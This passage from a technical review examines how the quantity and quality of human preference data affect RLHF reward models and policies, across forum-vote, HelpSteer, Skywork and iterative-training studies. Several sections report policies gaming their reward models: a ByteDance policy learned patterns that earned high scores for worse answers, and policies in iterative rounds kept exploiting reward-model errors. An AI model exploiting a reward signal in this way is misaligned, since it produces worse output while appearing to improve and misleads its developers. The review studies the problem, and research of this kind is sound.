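However, data from a narrow source with reliable votes can be much better than data from a broad source with unreliable votes. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025), a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs of answers from each of three web forums, using the users' votes as labels. The model scored 69.0 on RewardBench with data from Quora, 77.0 with Reddit and 84.4 with StackExchange, where people answer technical and professional questions. The choice of forum therefore made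 a difference of 15 points with no change in the amount of data. Data from StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang and colleagues then collected about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, over 200 times as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues had. For each pair, they took two answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred, so nobody was paid to judge them. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once, and tracked the loss on 12 test sets.

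Three of the sets were adversarial, with well-written answers that contained errors or missed the point. Six were objective, with answers that were demonstrably right or wrong, such as code and mathematics. The other three were subjective, with preferences from visitors to Chatbot Arena, trained annotators, and GPT-4.

| Test sets | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | kept improving | kept improving | kept improving |
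| Objective | no improvement on any set | slight improvement on two sets, decline on some harder ones | kept improving on all six |
| Subjective | no improvement | no improvement | no improvement |

Training on millions of further comparisons improved the 72-billion-parameter reward model's results on the objective tests, which cover mathematics and code, but did not improve the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. A developer who had trained only the smaller model would have concluded too soon that the data was at fault.

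The results on the subjective tests are harder to explain. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models came to weigh style differently from the tests' judges. The models relied on length and formatting at first but gradually stopped. Accuracy reached 82% very early and stayed there on pairs where the forum preferred the longer answer, but on pairs where it preferred the shorter one, accuracy started at 57% and rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. A reward model that has learned to ignore length will lose points on a test whose judges like long answers, even if it has become better at assessing content.

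Correcting the scores for length and formatting changed the results considerably on the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 test sets, and the 72-billion-parameter model then scored higher than the smaller one. But scores still did not rise with more data. The correction made almost no difference on the test set from trained annotators, where the models had also failed to improve. Style can therefore explain only part of the lack of improvement. Wang and colleagues leave the rest as an open question, but suggest that forum voters and the test sets' judges may also differ in preferences unrelated to style.

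They also used the reward models to pick the best of 256 responses by a chat model, and had AI judges assess the choices on two benchmarks. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is asked which answer is best from a human perspective, the largest reward model did best after training on 600,000 pairs. On Arena Hard, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, it kept improving until 10 million. The optimal amount of data differed by a factor of almost 17 between the two benchmarks, apparently mainly because one judge favored long answers more than the other.

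Training first on the 15 million votes also helped reward models that were then trained on ordinary preference datasets. The table shows Arena Hard scores for 7-billion-parameter reward models, each used to pick the best of 64 responses.

| Preference dataset | Comparisons | Without forum votes | With forum votes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 67.9 | 72.1 |
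| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 72.4 | 74.6 |

Training first on forum votes and then on 7,000 carefully annotated comparisons gave a better result than training on 100,000 comparisons alone. With 800,000 comparisons, the votes helped only half as much, and they made the result on Alpaca Eval slightly worse. Votes and annotated comparisons can partly replace each other. A developer who starts from a reward model already trained on millions of votes will need fewer paid comparisons, but can expect the returns from them to shrink sooner.

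Wang and colleagues ran one test with full policy training. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house comparisons, but trained one of them on the forum votes first. They then used each reward model to train a 32-billion-parameter policy. Adding the votes raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on code, from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing and from 70.3 to 71.4 on open questions. Creative writing is highly subjective, so the flat scores on the subjective tests did not mean that the votes were useless for such tasks. They did not repeat the policy training with different numbers of votes, so this result does not show how the gains change as votes are added.

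For subjective qualities, they conclude that progress depends more on better ways of annotating preferences than on more forum data. This limit applies to forum votes, and models might still learn these qualities from other human judgements.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that a reward model's validation loss falls predictably as its size and training compute increase. This makes larger reward models more attractive, but the paper doesn't examine the effect of adding human comparisons, so it doesn't help a developer decide how many more to buy.

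### More prompts for policy training

Hou and colleagues also varied the data for policy training. They used PPO to train policies on more than 200,000 collected prompts and tested the policies during training. The reward model gave the policies steadily higher scores throughout, but their performance on mathematics and programming tests rose quickly at first and then almost stopped improving, so most of the prompts contributed very little to performance on those tests.

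Sampling more responses per prompt also had limited value. The table gives the average score of a 9-billion-parameter policy on five tests of reasoning and knowledge. Before reinforcement learning, the average was 50.7.

| Responses per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |

Quadrupling the responses added 0.7 points with the smaller reward model and 0.1 with the larger one. Switching to the larger reward model at 4 responses added 1.2. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have overfitted the noise in human preference labels, which would make label quality the limiting factor for chat.

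Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance tried a much larger expansion in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They added five million newly collected training prompts, with no new human comparisons, to an original set of one million. The policy did no better than before. Its test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

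To find out why, the team examined the reward model's scores for the policy's responses to the new prompts. The model compared each response with a reference answer, and a score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, which suggested that the policy nearly always beat the reference. When the researchers read the responses, however, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were in fact worse. The policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated, and this problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

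The team then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, since the policy had not yet learned to exploit the reward model on those. Adding these to the original prompts raised the larger policy's overall score on the harder of two test sets from 34.0 to 35.1. In a test with the smaller policy, performance fell noticeably when the team used 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10%.

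The selection began with the lowest-scoring prompts, so a larger share presumably added prompts on which the reward model was easier to exploit. Because quality changed along with amount, the result doesn't prove that more data is harmful. Shen, Liu and colleagues themselves conclude that good training prompts are scarce.

In the same study, the team scored different tasks in different ways, and the results are further evidence that the reward signal was the bottleneck. When a program could check the answer, for instance by running code, test scores improved throughout training. When the reward model could compare the response with a known correct answer, they improved until about step 2,800. When it had only a sample answer chosen by another reward model, they improved until about step 2,100 and then fell. The tasks differed in other ways too, but this order is what one would expect if prompts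 are useful only while the scoring is reliable. New comparisons of the policy's latest responses could in principle keep the scoring reliable for longer.

### Larger policies gain less

The value of a reward model also depends on the policy it trains. Hou and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter reward model improved a 9-billion-parameter policy by an average of 4.4% on reasoning tests, but a 200-billion-parameter policy by only 1.9%. Earlier, Gao and colleagues had found that their 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than their 1.2-billion-parameter policy, as scored by their gold reward model, although the larger policy was no more prone to overoptimisation.

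One likely reason is that a larger policy already writes better responses before reinforcement learning begins, so the reward model has less to correct. Another is that a fixed reward model may be unable to distinguish the finer differences between a strong policy's responses. The experiments don't separate these explanations, which matters to developers because better comparisons could help only with the second. In either case, a dataset that greatly improved one generation of models may improve the next only slightly, even if the annotators work just as well.

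### From a better reward model to a better policy

Most experiments that found lasting gains from more comparisons measured the reward model, while most that found early plateaus measured the policy. Razin and colleagues proved that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily train a better policy, so this difference explains some of the apparent disagreement.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that reward models that are more accurate on a fixed test can produce worse policies. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories, some by reasoning in writing before giving a verdict and others by giving the verdict immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when the judges were used to train policies, those that answered immediately produced the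 better policy in seven of eight matched settings, as scored by a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than later versions that scored higher on the fixed test.

The study varied the judges' size and training, not the number of comparisons, and the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. Its ranking of policies depends on the gold judge, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the study gives developers a reason not to predict how much a policy will improve from a gain like 1.1 points per doubling.

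Either the reward model or policy training can be the bottleneck. In the study by Hou and colleagues, using the reward model to pick the best of several responses improved results on reasoning tests far more than training the policy against the same reward model did. Some gap is normal because this method, best-of-N, gets several attempts at each question. Still, the reward model could identify better answers than the policy learned to write, and a developer in that position may gain more from improving policy training than from buying more comparisons. At ByteDance, the reward model gave higher scores to worse answers, and more prompts could not have corrected this. That would have required new human judgements of those answers, or tasks that a program can check.

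## Experiments that change the quality of the data

A developer can try to get better comparisons instead of buying more. Researchers have hired more qualified annotators, clarified their instructions, asked several people about the same pair, discarded doubtful labels and rewritten the prompts. At Meta, collecting three opinions per pair instead of one did not improve the trained reward model, but at Skywork AI, more careful human checking helped more than any other step. Much of this difference probably comes from the kind of error involved, since a reward model can average out random mistakes but learns the ones that annotators share.

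### Adding errors on purpose

Shen and colleagues measured how much random labeling errors damage reward models. They took the four public datasets they had used to study dataset size, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random share of the pairs, and trained reward models on the result. The table shows how much of its accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

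| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| 1B | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| 7B | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| 7B, chat version | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped, but that conclusion is too strong. If the reward model in the earlier example, with 70% accuracy, kept 95% of that accuracy, it would fall to 66.5% and lose about a sixth of its lead over guessing. If it kept 79%, as the 7-billion-parameter model did on HH-RLHF, it would fall to 55% and lose three-quarters of that lead.

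Still, most of the models tolerated the noise well, because accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher score. If 90% of annotators would choose response A over response B, 66% of the labels still favour A after 30% are flipped, so the reward model should still rank A first, but with less confidence. The models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as the noise increased. On UltraFeedback, this even made their confidence more realistic, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

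Lower confidence could do more harm in policy training, because policies learn slowly when scores are close together. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 90% preference corresponds to a score difference of 2.2, and a 66% preference to a difference of only 0.66. Shen and colleagues didn't measure this effect, but flipped labels clearly hurt the policies in the film-review experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues.

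Removing a 30% random error rate would therefore recover between 5% and 21% of a reward model's accuracy, usually closer to 5%. A developer can do this only once, because few random errors would remain afterwards.

### Three annotators for every pair

Nie and colleagues at Meta tested whether it is worth paying for several opinions on each pair of chat responses. They took pairs from user traffic and had three annotators judge each pair independently. From these judgements they made three training sets. The first contained only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, the second contained all three labels for every pair, including conflicting ones, and the third contained every pair with one of its three labels picked at random.

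They trained two kinds of reward model on each set. A pointwise model scores each response separately, while a pairwise model reads both responses and picks one. They then measured accuracy on two test sets, one with a single random label per pair and one with only unanimous pairs.

| Training labels | Pointwise, single-label test | Pointwise, unanimous test | Pairwise, single-label test | Pairwise, unanimous test |
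|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All three labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

On the unanimous test set, training improved the pointwise model by about 4 points and the pairwise model by 5 to 6. On the single-label test set, the pointwise model gained 1.2 points at most and the pairwise model 1.5 to 2.4. A team with only the single-label test set could easily have concluded that the new comparisons had not improved the pointwise model.

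Progress is harder to see on the single-label test because it includes pairs on which the annotators disagreed. When they split two to one, a randomly chosen label matches the majority only two-thirds of the time, so even a model that always predicted the majority would score 67% on those pairs. The formula for noisy test labels predicts the same effect. The unanimous test contains the easier pairs, so it is good for comparing versions of a reward model but overstates their accuracy on harder pairs.

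For training, unanimous labels were no better than single ones. Models trained on the three sets scored within a point of each other on the unanimous test, and the results have no error margins, so the differences could be due to chance. The unanimous set's cleaner labels may have made up for its smaller size, but a developer also has to pay for the discarded pairs. The experiment probably understates the case for single labels, because a developer who asks one annotator per pair can afford three times as many pairs. A sensible use of the money would be to collect several opinions on each test pair and one on each training pair.

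Nie and colleagues warn that how engaging a chat response is depends heavily on taste, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. They were stricter when they taught the characters when to send a picture, keeping only examples on which several reviewers agreed.

### Agreement that comes from filtering

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the best-known case for small, carefully checked collections. For the first, *HelpSteer* (2023), annotators took a training course ending with a test on 35 sample responses, and a single annotator then rated each response. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used at least three annotators per response and added two more when the helpfulness ratings were far apart. They also clarified the instructions, had people review every annotation at least twice, and removed annotators who were untrustworthy or consistently disagreed with the others.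 They discarded about half of all the annotations, which left roughly 10,000 pairs of responses.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model scored 66.1 on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer and 88.8 after training on HelpSteer2. The same base model scored 73.9 with HH-RLHF, which has about ten times as many pairs as HelpSteer2. But between HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, NVIDIA changed the prompts and responses as well as how it checked the annotations. A single model wrote the responses in HelpSteer, while a mixture of mostly stronger models and a few human writers wrote those in HelpSteer2. The improvement of almost 23 points therefore can't be credited to careful annotation alone.

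Agreement between annotators also rose. NVIDIA measured it with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after the improvements, and to 0.791 after NVIDIA removed another 10% of the samples because annotators disagreed on them.

Part of the rise in agreement comes from the filtering rather than from annotators becoming more consistent. When a response had up to five ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed most. This kind of rule can produce agreement even when ratings are random. If five people toss coins to choose between A and B, at least three of them will always make the same choice, and keeping those three gives perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but the filtering still raises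 agreement.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) released direct comparisons that annotators had made alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.489 for the raw comparisons. Keeping the three most similar answers per pair and dropping the pairs that still showed wide disagreement raised it to 0.843. Dropping pairs with no clear overall winner raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs. No one changed an answer, so high agreement in a filtered dataset is weak evidence that annotators judged consistently. Meta's results suggest that filtering for agreement does not necessarily produce a better reward model.

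After cleaning these comparisons, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues got further gains from them without any new annotation. The annotators had recorded whether the preferred response was slightly better, better or much better. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training, which ignores these distinctions, reached 91.5 on RewardBench. Giving stronger preferences proportionally more weight raised the score to 92.7, and starting from a model already trained on the helpfulness ratings raised it to 93.7.

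The annotators' written reasons were less useful. A model trained to write a reason before naming the better response scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0.

### Specialist annotators

NVIDIA sought expert annotators for its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). It has 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many as the previous set. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for any of the 13 languages other than English. The table shows how the same 70-billion-parameter model scored on two reward-model tests after training on different parts of the data.

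| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Science only | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| General, science and code | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Multilingual only | 82.4 | 69.4 |

Replacing the old dataset with all of the new one improved the scores by only 1.2 and 0.3 points. The science comparisons alone did just as well, although there were fewer than 5,000. The larger gains came from leaving out parts of the data, which suggests that the parts conflict. For instance, the reward model trained on the English parts favored long answers much more than the one trained on the multilingual part.

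The code comparisons show how annotation instructions can lower a reward model's score when they ask for qualities the test doesn't measure. NVIDIA had asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the code questions in both tests are scored only on correctness. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the reward model trained only on code scored 54.8 and the one trained only on science scored 66.7. The code annotators' work may still be valuable, since programmers care about readable code, but these tests can't measure that value.

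The reward models ranked differently when they were used to train policies. On Arena Hard, the starting policy scored 62.4. Training it against the multilingual reward model, the best one on RM-Bench, raised this to only 69.8, while the English reward model raised it to 87.0. NVIDIA's previous reward model, built with HelpSteer2 data, raised it to 80.7. So the older data added about 18 points, and the newer English data and newer base model together added another 6.

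Specialists therefore brought a second, smaller improvement, largely by covering new kinds of task. Agreement had almost no room left to rise, and kappa after filtering went from 0.878 in the previous dataset to 0.890.

### Giving annotators more to work with

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) provides the clearest evidence in favour of careful human checking. The experiment started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 across several tests, and the same annotators checked extra training pairs under three conditions. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the average rose by 0.4 points. When they also saw notes on the type of task, the qualities a good answer should have and how to judge the pair, it rose by 1.1. When they followed a full protocol, it rose by 3.2. The protocol required annotators to use a search engine for factual claims and a language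 model to run code, but they always made the final decision themselves.

Each condition used a different set of pairs. Liu and colleagues had checked beforehand that the sets were about equally useful, but reward models trained on them still differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from unaided checking could therefore be due to chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to explain that way.

This result is compatible with Meta's because the two teams made different changes. Meta's extra annotators repeated the same judgement with the same information, which mainly reduces random error. A search engine can correct an error that all three annotators would have made, such as believing a confident but false claim. Skywork's tests also include many questions with right answers, where there is more to look up than in a casual chat.

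In a separate comparison by Liu and colleagues, checking by language models raised the average by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already checked added 0.9 points, which makes it a way to get more use out of human checks with little extra effort.

Checking preference pairs also mattered at a much larger scale. In an early version of the project, with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, whereas adding checked pairs kept improving it. The unchecked pairs came from public datasets, and Liu and colleagues had set aside the pairs with human labels for an earlier stage. Other models therefore probably produced most of the unchecked labels, so the result is weak evidence about human feedback.

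The discarded pairs were also useful. When the researchers reversed the labels that their checks had rejected and trained on those pairs too, the average score of their best reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing random labels would only have produced more random labels, so many of the rejected labels must have been consistently wrong, at least by the standard of the people and models doing the checking.

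Skywork's pipeline could continue to produce gains because the team kept looking for new weaknesses in the reward model. In each of eight iterations, they tested the model on pairs that people had checked and searched the unchecked pool for similar ones. They retrieved up to eight new pairs for each pair the model got wrong, four if it was right with 60% confidence and one if it was right with 90%. They compared the checking methods only in the first iteration because repeating the whole process took too long, so it is unknown whether the protocol would add another 3.2 points in the eighth. The switch to better tools happens only once, so later gains would have to come from finding new kinds of mistake.

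### Rewriting the prompts

Some comparisons are uninformative because of the prompt. One prompt in UltraFeedback asks, without context, how long the needle inside the monkey's ear is. One response gives 2 cm and another 2.5 cm, and no annotator could sensibly choose between them.

In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) tried to repair such prompts, which they call instructions. They kept the labelling method the same and used no human labels. For each of 32,000 prompts, the policy wrote two responses and a reward model scored them. If the lower score fell below a threshold, GPT-4o assessed the prompt for faults like ambiguity or missing information and rewrote it. The policy then answered the new version, and the process repeated up to three times. The reward model then labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained the policy on them with DPO.

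Rewriting weak prompts raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 11.9% to 18.8% for a policy based on Llama 3 8B, and from 13.0% to 14.6% for one based on Mistral 7B. Discarding the weak prompts instead lowered the Llama policy's win rate to 9.0%.

When Lee and colleagues varied the number of passes, most of the improvement came from the early ones, and later ones added little or none. Similarly, in another of their experiments, rewriting every prompt once gave a win rate of 19.5%, slightly better than rewriting the weak ones up to three times. Once a prompt is clear, there is little left to fix, and excessive rewriting can make the responses too uniform.

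They also added one rewrite per prompt to three methods that generate new data and retrain the policy in rounds. The adjusted win rate was 0.1 to 1.5 points higher than without rewriting after two rounds, and 0.3 to 0.7 points higher after three. These gains were much smaller than those from rewriting on a fixed dataset.

Rewriting can also change the task. In a human evaluation of 60 rewritten prompts, 88% kept the core of the original request and 8% had changed substantially. For example, a question about chopping vegetables with a corkscrew became an instruction to chop them safely with a knife. Users will still ask strange and unclear questions, so a policy trained only on rewritten prompts may get too little training on them.

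### Why annotators disagree

Annotators can disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the prompt or the instructions are unclear, or because they want different things. The monkey's needle is an example of an unclear prompt. In HelpSteer2, some of the disagreement came from the instructions, which didn't specify whether coherence ratings should take earlier turns of the conversation into account or how to rate helpfulness when a request was unclear.

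Annotators' habits also affect the data. In HelpSteer3, one vendor's annotators often called a response "better", while the annotators at another vendor, which did the multilingual work, more often chose "slightly better" or ended up with a tie. The vendors may have trained people differently, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier for every model. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Reading order may have caused this, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

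Better instructions can remove some of this disagreement, but the available figures allow only a rough estimate of how much. Subtracting kappa from 1 gives the remaining disagreement as a share of the disagreement expected by chance. The table shows how much of this disagreement disappeared as NVIDIA improved HelpSteer2.

| Quality rated | Kappa before | Kappa after | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
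| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 46% |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 45% |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 29% |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 26% |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 17% |

Clearer instructions probably account for well under half of the disagreement about helpfulness, because the 45% also includes the effects of extra reviews, removing annotators and keeping the ratings that agreed most. To isolate the effect of the instructions, a developer could have similar annotators judge the same pairs using the old and new instructions, then compare all the unfiltered answers.

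Some disagreement would remain with excellent instructions. In the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues, even the researchers, who knew exactly what the project was looking for, disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Asking the same people to judge the same pairs again some weeks later would help explain why, since people with settled tastes will usually repeat their earlier answers and people who were guessing often won't.

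Changing the instructions also has a drawback, because old and new labels then follow different standards. Nie and colleagues deliberately kept Meta's guidelines almost constant and believe this is why successive batches of comparisons worked well together. They made an exception after the twelfth version of their characters began to overuse emojis, adjusting both the guidelines and the mix of training data, and emoji use fell to a more suitable level. A correction like this solves one specific problem, so repeating the gain requires finding another problem of the same size.

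### Treating disagreement as information

If annotators disagree because their tastes differ, a majority label discards useful information about those differences. Suppose 60% of people prefer thorough career advice and 40% prefer a short list. A reward model trained on majority labels will favour thorough advice for everyone. A developer could instead model the difference and match the advice to each user's preference.

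*Steerable Pluralism* (2025) describes one way of doing this with HelpSteer2. A language model predicts each response's scores for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, and the system picks the response whose scores are closest to a chosen target. If a user wants a helpfulness of 4 and a verbosity of 1, the system picks a response with scores of 3 and 1 over one with 4 and 3, although the second is more helpful. A user who wants thorough answers would get the second response instead. Because the dataset's ratings combine several annotators' opinions, this approach can represent different targets but can't show which annotator held which view.

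HelpSteer3 offers some indirect evidence that differences between groups of annotators are worth modelling. Adding the multilingual comparisons to the English ones lowered the JudgeBench result from 73.7 to 68.9 for conventional reward models, which give each response a single score. Wang, Zeng and colleagues also trained a reward model that writes a critique before scoring and can therefore adapt its standards to the request. Adding the same comparisons raised that model's result from 73.4 to 75.1. The comparison isn't exact because this model was built on a different base model, but the results suggest that some of the apparent conflict in the data came from forcing different standards into one score.

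## Experiments that repeat the whole cycle

Most of the experiments so far collected comparisons once and then trained on them. In a real project, each round affects the next because the retrained policy generates different responses for annotators to judge. Fresh responses can make the same annotators' work more useful, but mistakes can also carry over between rounds. Researchers have to repeat the whole cycle to see either effect.

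### Four simulated rounds

Wolf and colleagues ran the cycle four times, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters in place of annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. Before the first round, the researchers trained the policy on example answers from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset of instructions. Each round then had four steps:

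1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model picked the better one.
2. The researchers trained a new reward model on the comparisons, always starting from the same checkpoint.
3. They trained a policy against this reward model for 6,000 steps of PPO, with a small KL penalty.
4. Every 300 steps, they used the gold reward model to score the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions.

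They repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

In the first round, overoptimisation pushed the policy's gold score below zero once its KL divergence from the starting point passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that had restarted from the original checkpoint kept a positive gold score even at that divergence. The reward model had learned to score more accurately the kinds of responses that its predecessor had overrated.

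For most variants, the gains began to level off after three rounds, partly because the reward model's scores had moved closer to the gold scores and left less for another round to correct. But the gap never closed completely, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every variant. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores, which can reveal errors on the highest-scoring responses that an average hides. In every round, the distributions moved apart again when the policy moved far from its starting point.

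The plateau appeared after only 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons, so it can't be a general limit of preference data. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, reward models were still improving at 64,000 comparisons. The plateau was partly due to the small size of the reward models, since those with 160 million parameters consistently reached higher gold scores than those with 70 million.

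### More comparisons or fresher ones

A new round provides more comparisons and fresher ones. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of selecting comparisons, which helps separate these two benefits. They pooled all the comparisons so far, used only those from the latest round, or sampled across all rounds to get the same number as in one round.

Pooling worked best, most clearly at KL divergences between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had four times as much data as the others. Training on the latest round alone kept the amount of data fixed at 1,000 comparisons but still produced much better policies than the first round had. That improvement must come from fresher data, since nothing else about the data had changed. The evidence for this improvement is somewhat weaker than for the other results because this variant had only four seeds.

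The experiment doesn't show how much freshness adds once the data is pooled. Measuring that would have required another run with 4,000 comparisons of the original policy's responses.

Pooling rounds of equal size also makes the gains shrink, because each round enlarges the dataset by a smaller proportion. The second round doubles the data, the third adds 50% and the fourth adds 33%. If quality rises by the same amount with every doubling, the third round produces 58% of the second round's gain and the fourth produces 42% of it, even if the new comparisons are just as good. To get equal gains after a first round of 1,000 comparisons, a developer would have to collect 1,000 in the second round, 2,000 in the third and 4,000 in the fourth.

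The procedure also uses the same prompts in every round, so later rounds add only new responses. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, new prompts helped more than additional responses to old ones. New prompts might therefore have delayed the plateau.

### Why freshness runs out

The arithmetic of pooling can't explain why gains would shrink when the amount of data stays fixed. Wolf and colleagues discuss a possible explanation from research on performative prediction, which studies predictions that change what they predict. A reward model's predictions change the text it scores, because the policy learns to write whatever the model scores highly.

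Suppose a developer trains a policy against a reward model, collects comparisons of the policy's responses, and retrains the reward model on them. If retraining produces the same reward model, that model is "performatively stable", and repeating the process would change nothing. Under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining approaches such a model by removing the same fraction of the remaining distance each round. If that fraction were half, the first round would cover 50% of the original distance, the second 25% and the third 12.5%.

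One of the conditions is that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally violates it, so this convergence isn't guaranteed. Even a stable reward model only has to be the best model of its kind for the responses its policy generates, so it could be wrong about good responses that the policy never produces.

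Retraining could even reinforce the reward model's errors. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse a cycle in which the reward model learns only from the current policy's responses. The policy therefore affects what the next reward model learns, but ordinary training does not account for this effect. They show that the policy can keep exploiting a weakness in the reward model while the resulting data reinforces the error. In their small-scale tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

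Gauthier and colleagues propose a penalty that makes policy training account for its effect on the next reward model. With a 1-billion-parameter language model, the penalty led to better responses than the ordinary cycle. Wolf and colleagues found that ordinary retraining helped even when they used only the latest comparisons, so retraining doesn't always lead to collapse. Still, if a new round makes the policy worse, the annotators may not be the cause.

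### Recovering from a bad round

The choice of starting policy also mattered. In the most reliable variants, Wolf and colleagues discarded the trained policy after each round and started again from the original checkpoint. This lost the previous round's training, but it also removed any bad behavior the policy had learned from the previous reward model.

When training continued from the latest policy instead, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had made its responses less varied, which left reinforcement learning with few alternatives to select from. With comparisons sampled the same way, a policy that restarted from the original checkpoint improved in every round.

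A compromise was to start each round from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and finishing parameters. Results improved steadily on average, especially with the larger reward model, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

A developer whose latest round brought no improvement can therefore retrain from an earlier checkpoint on the same comparisons before changing the annotation process. This test needs no new labels, and if the policy improves, the comparisons were useful after all. However, restarting discards any real progress the policy had made, and the policy has to make it again within the same number of steps.

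### Updating after every 64 choices

Rounds can also be much shorter. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared four ways of collecting preferences for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. For each of 200,000 training prompts, they collected one choice between two responses, in batches of 64.

| Method | Who writes the responses | How the pair is chosen |
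|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original policy throughout | At random |
| Periodic | A policy retrained after every 25,600 choices | At random |
| Online | A policy updated after every 64 choices | At random from 16 responses |
| Information-directed | A policy updated after every 64 choices | The pair out of 16 responses with the most uncertain outcome |

The researchers used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, in place of human annotators. For each pair of responses, they converted the difference between the model's scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and sampled the preferred response using that probability, so the labels were noisy. They judged each trained policy by its average probability of being preferred to the original policy on 1,000 new prompts.

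All three alternatives did much better than offline collection, and information-directed collection did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the offline method with 200,000. The periodic method, with rounds of 25,600 choices, would not yet have updated its policy by then, so it would have missed this early gain.

To get this result, Asghari and colleagues had to fix a problem that could easily have been mistaken for a sign that more data had stopped helping. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

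The original training signal was the reward model's probability that a response would beat its rival, minus 0.5. A response with a 40% chance of winning therefore received −0.1, which made it less probable. The researchers solved the problem by adding a small positive constant to every signal, and the policy continued to improve. A developer using the older method would have seen the policy get worse with further comparisons, although the update rule was the cause.

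### Choosing the most uncertain pair

The information-directed method selects pairs whose outcome the reward model can't yet predict. To find them, Asghari and colleagues attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, which added well under 5% to its parameters. The networks are trained on the same choices, but each starts from different random values. Their predictions tend to be similar for familiar kinds of response and to differ for unfamiliar ones.

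The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. For every pair, each of the 100 ensemble members estimates the probability that the first response will win. The method then selects the pair whose estimates have the highest variance.

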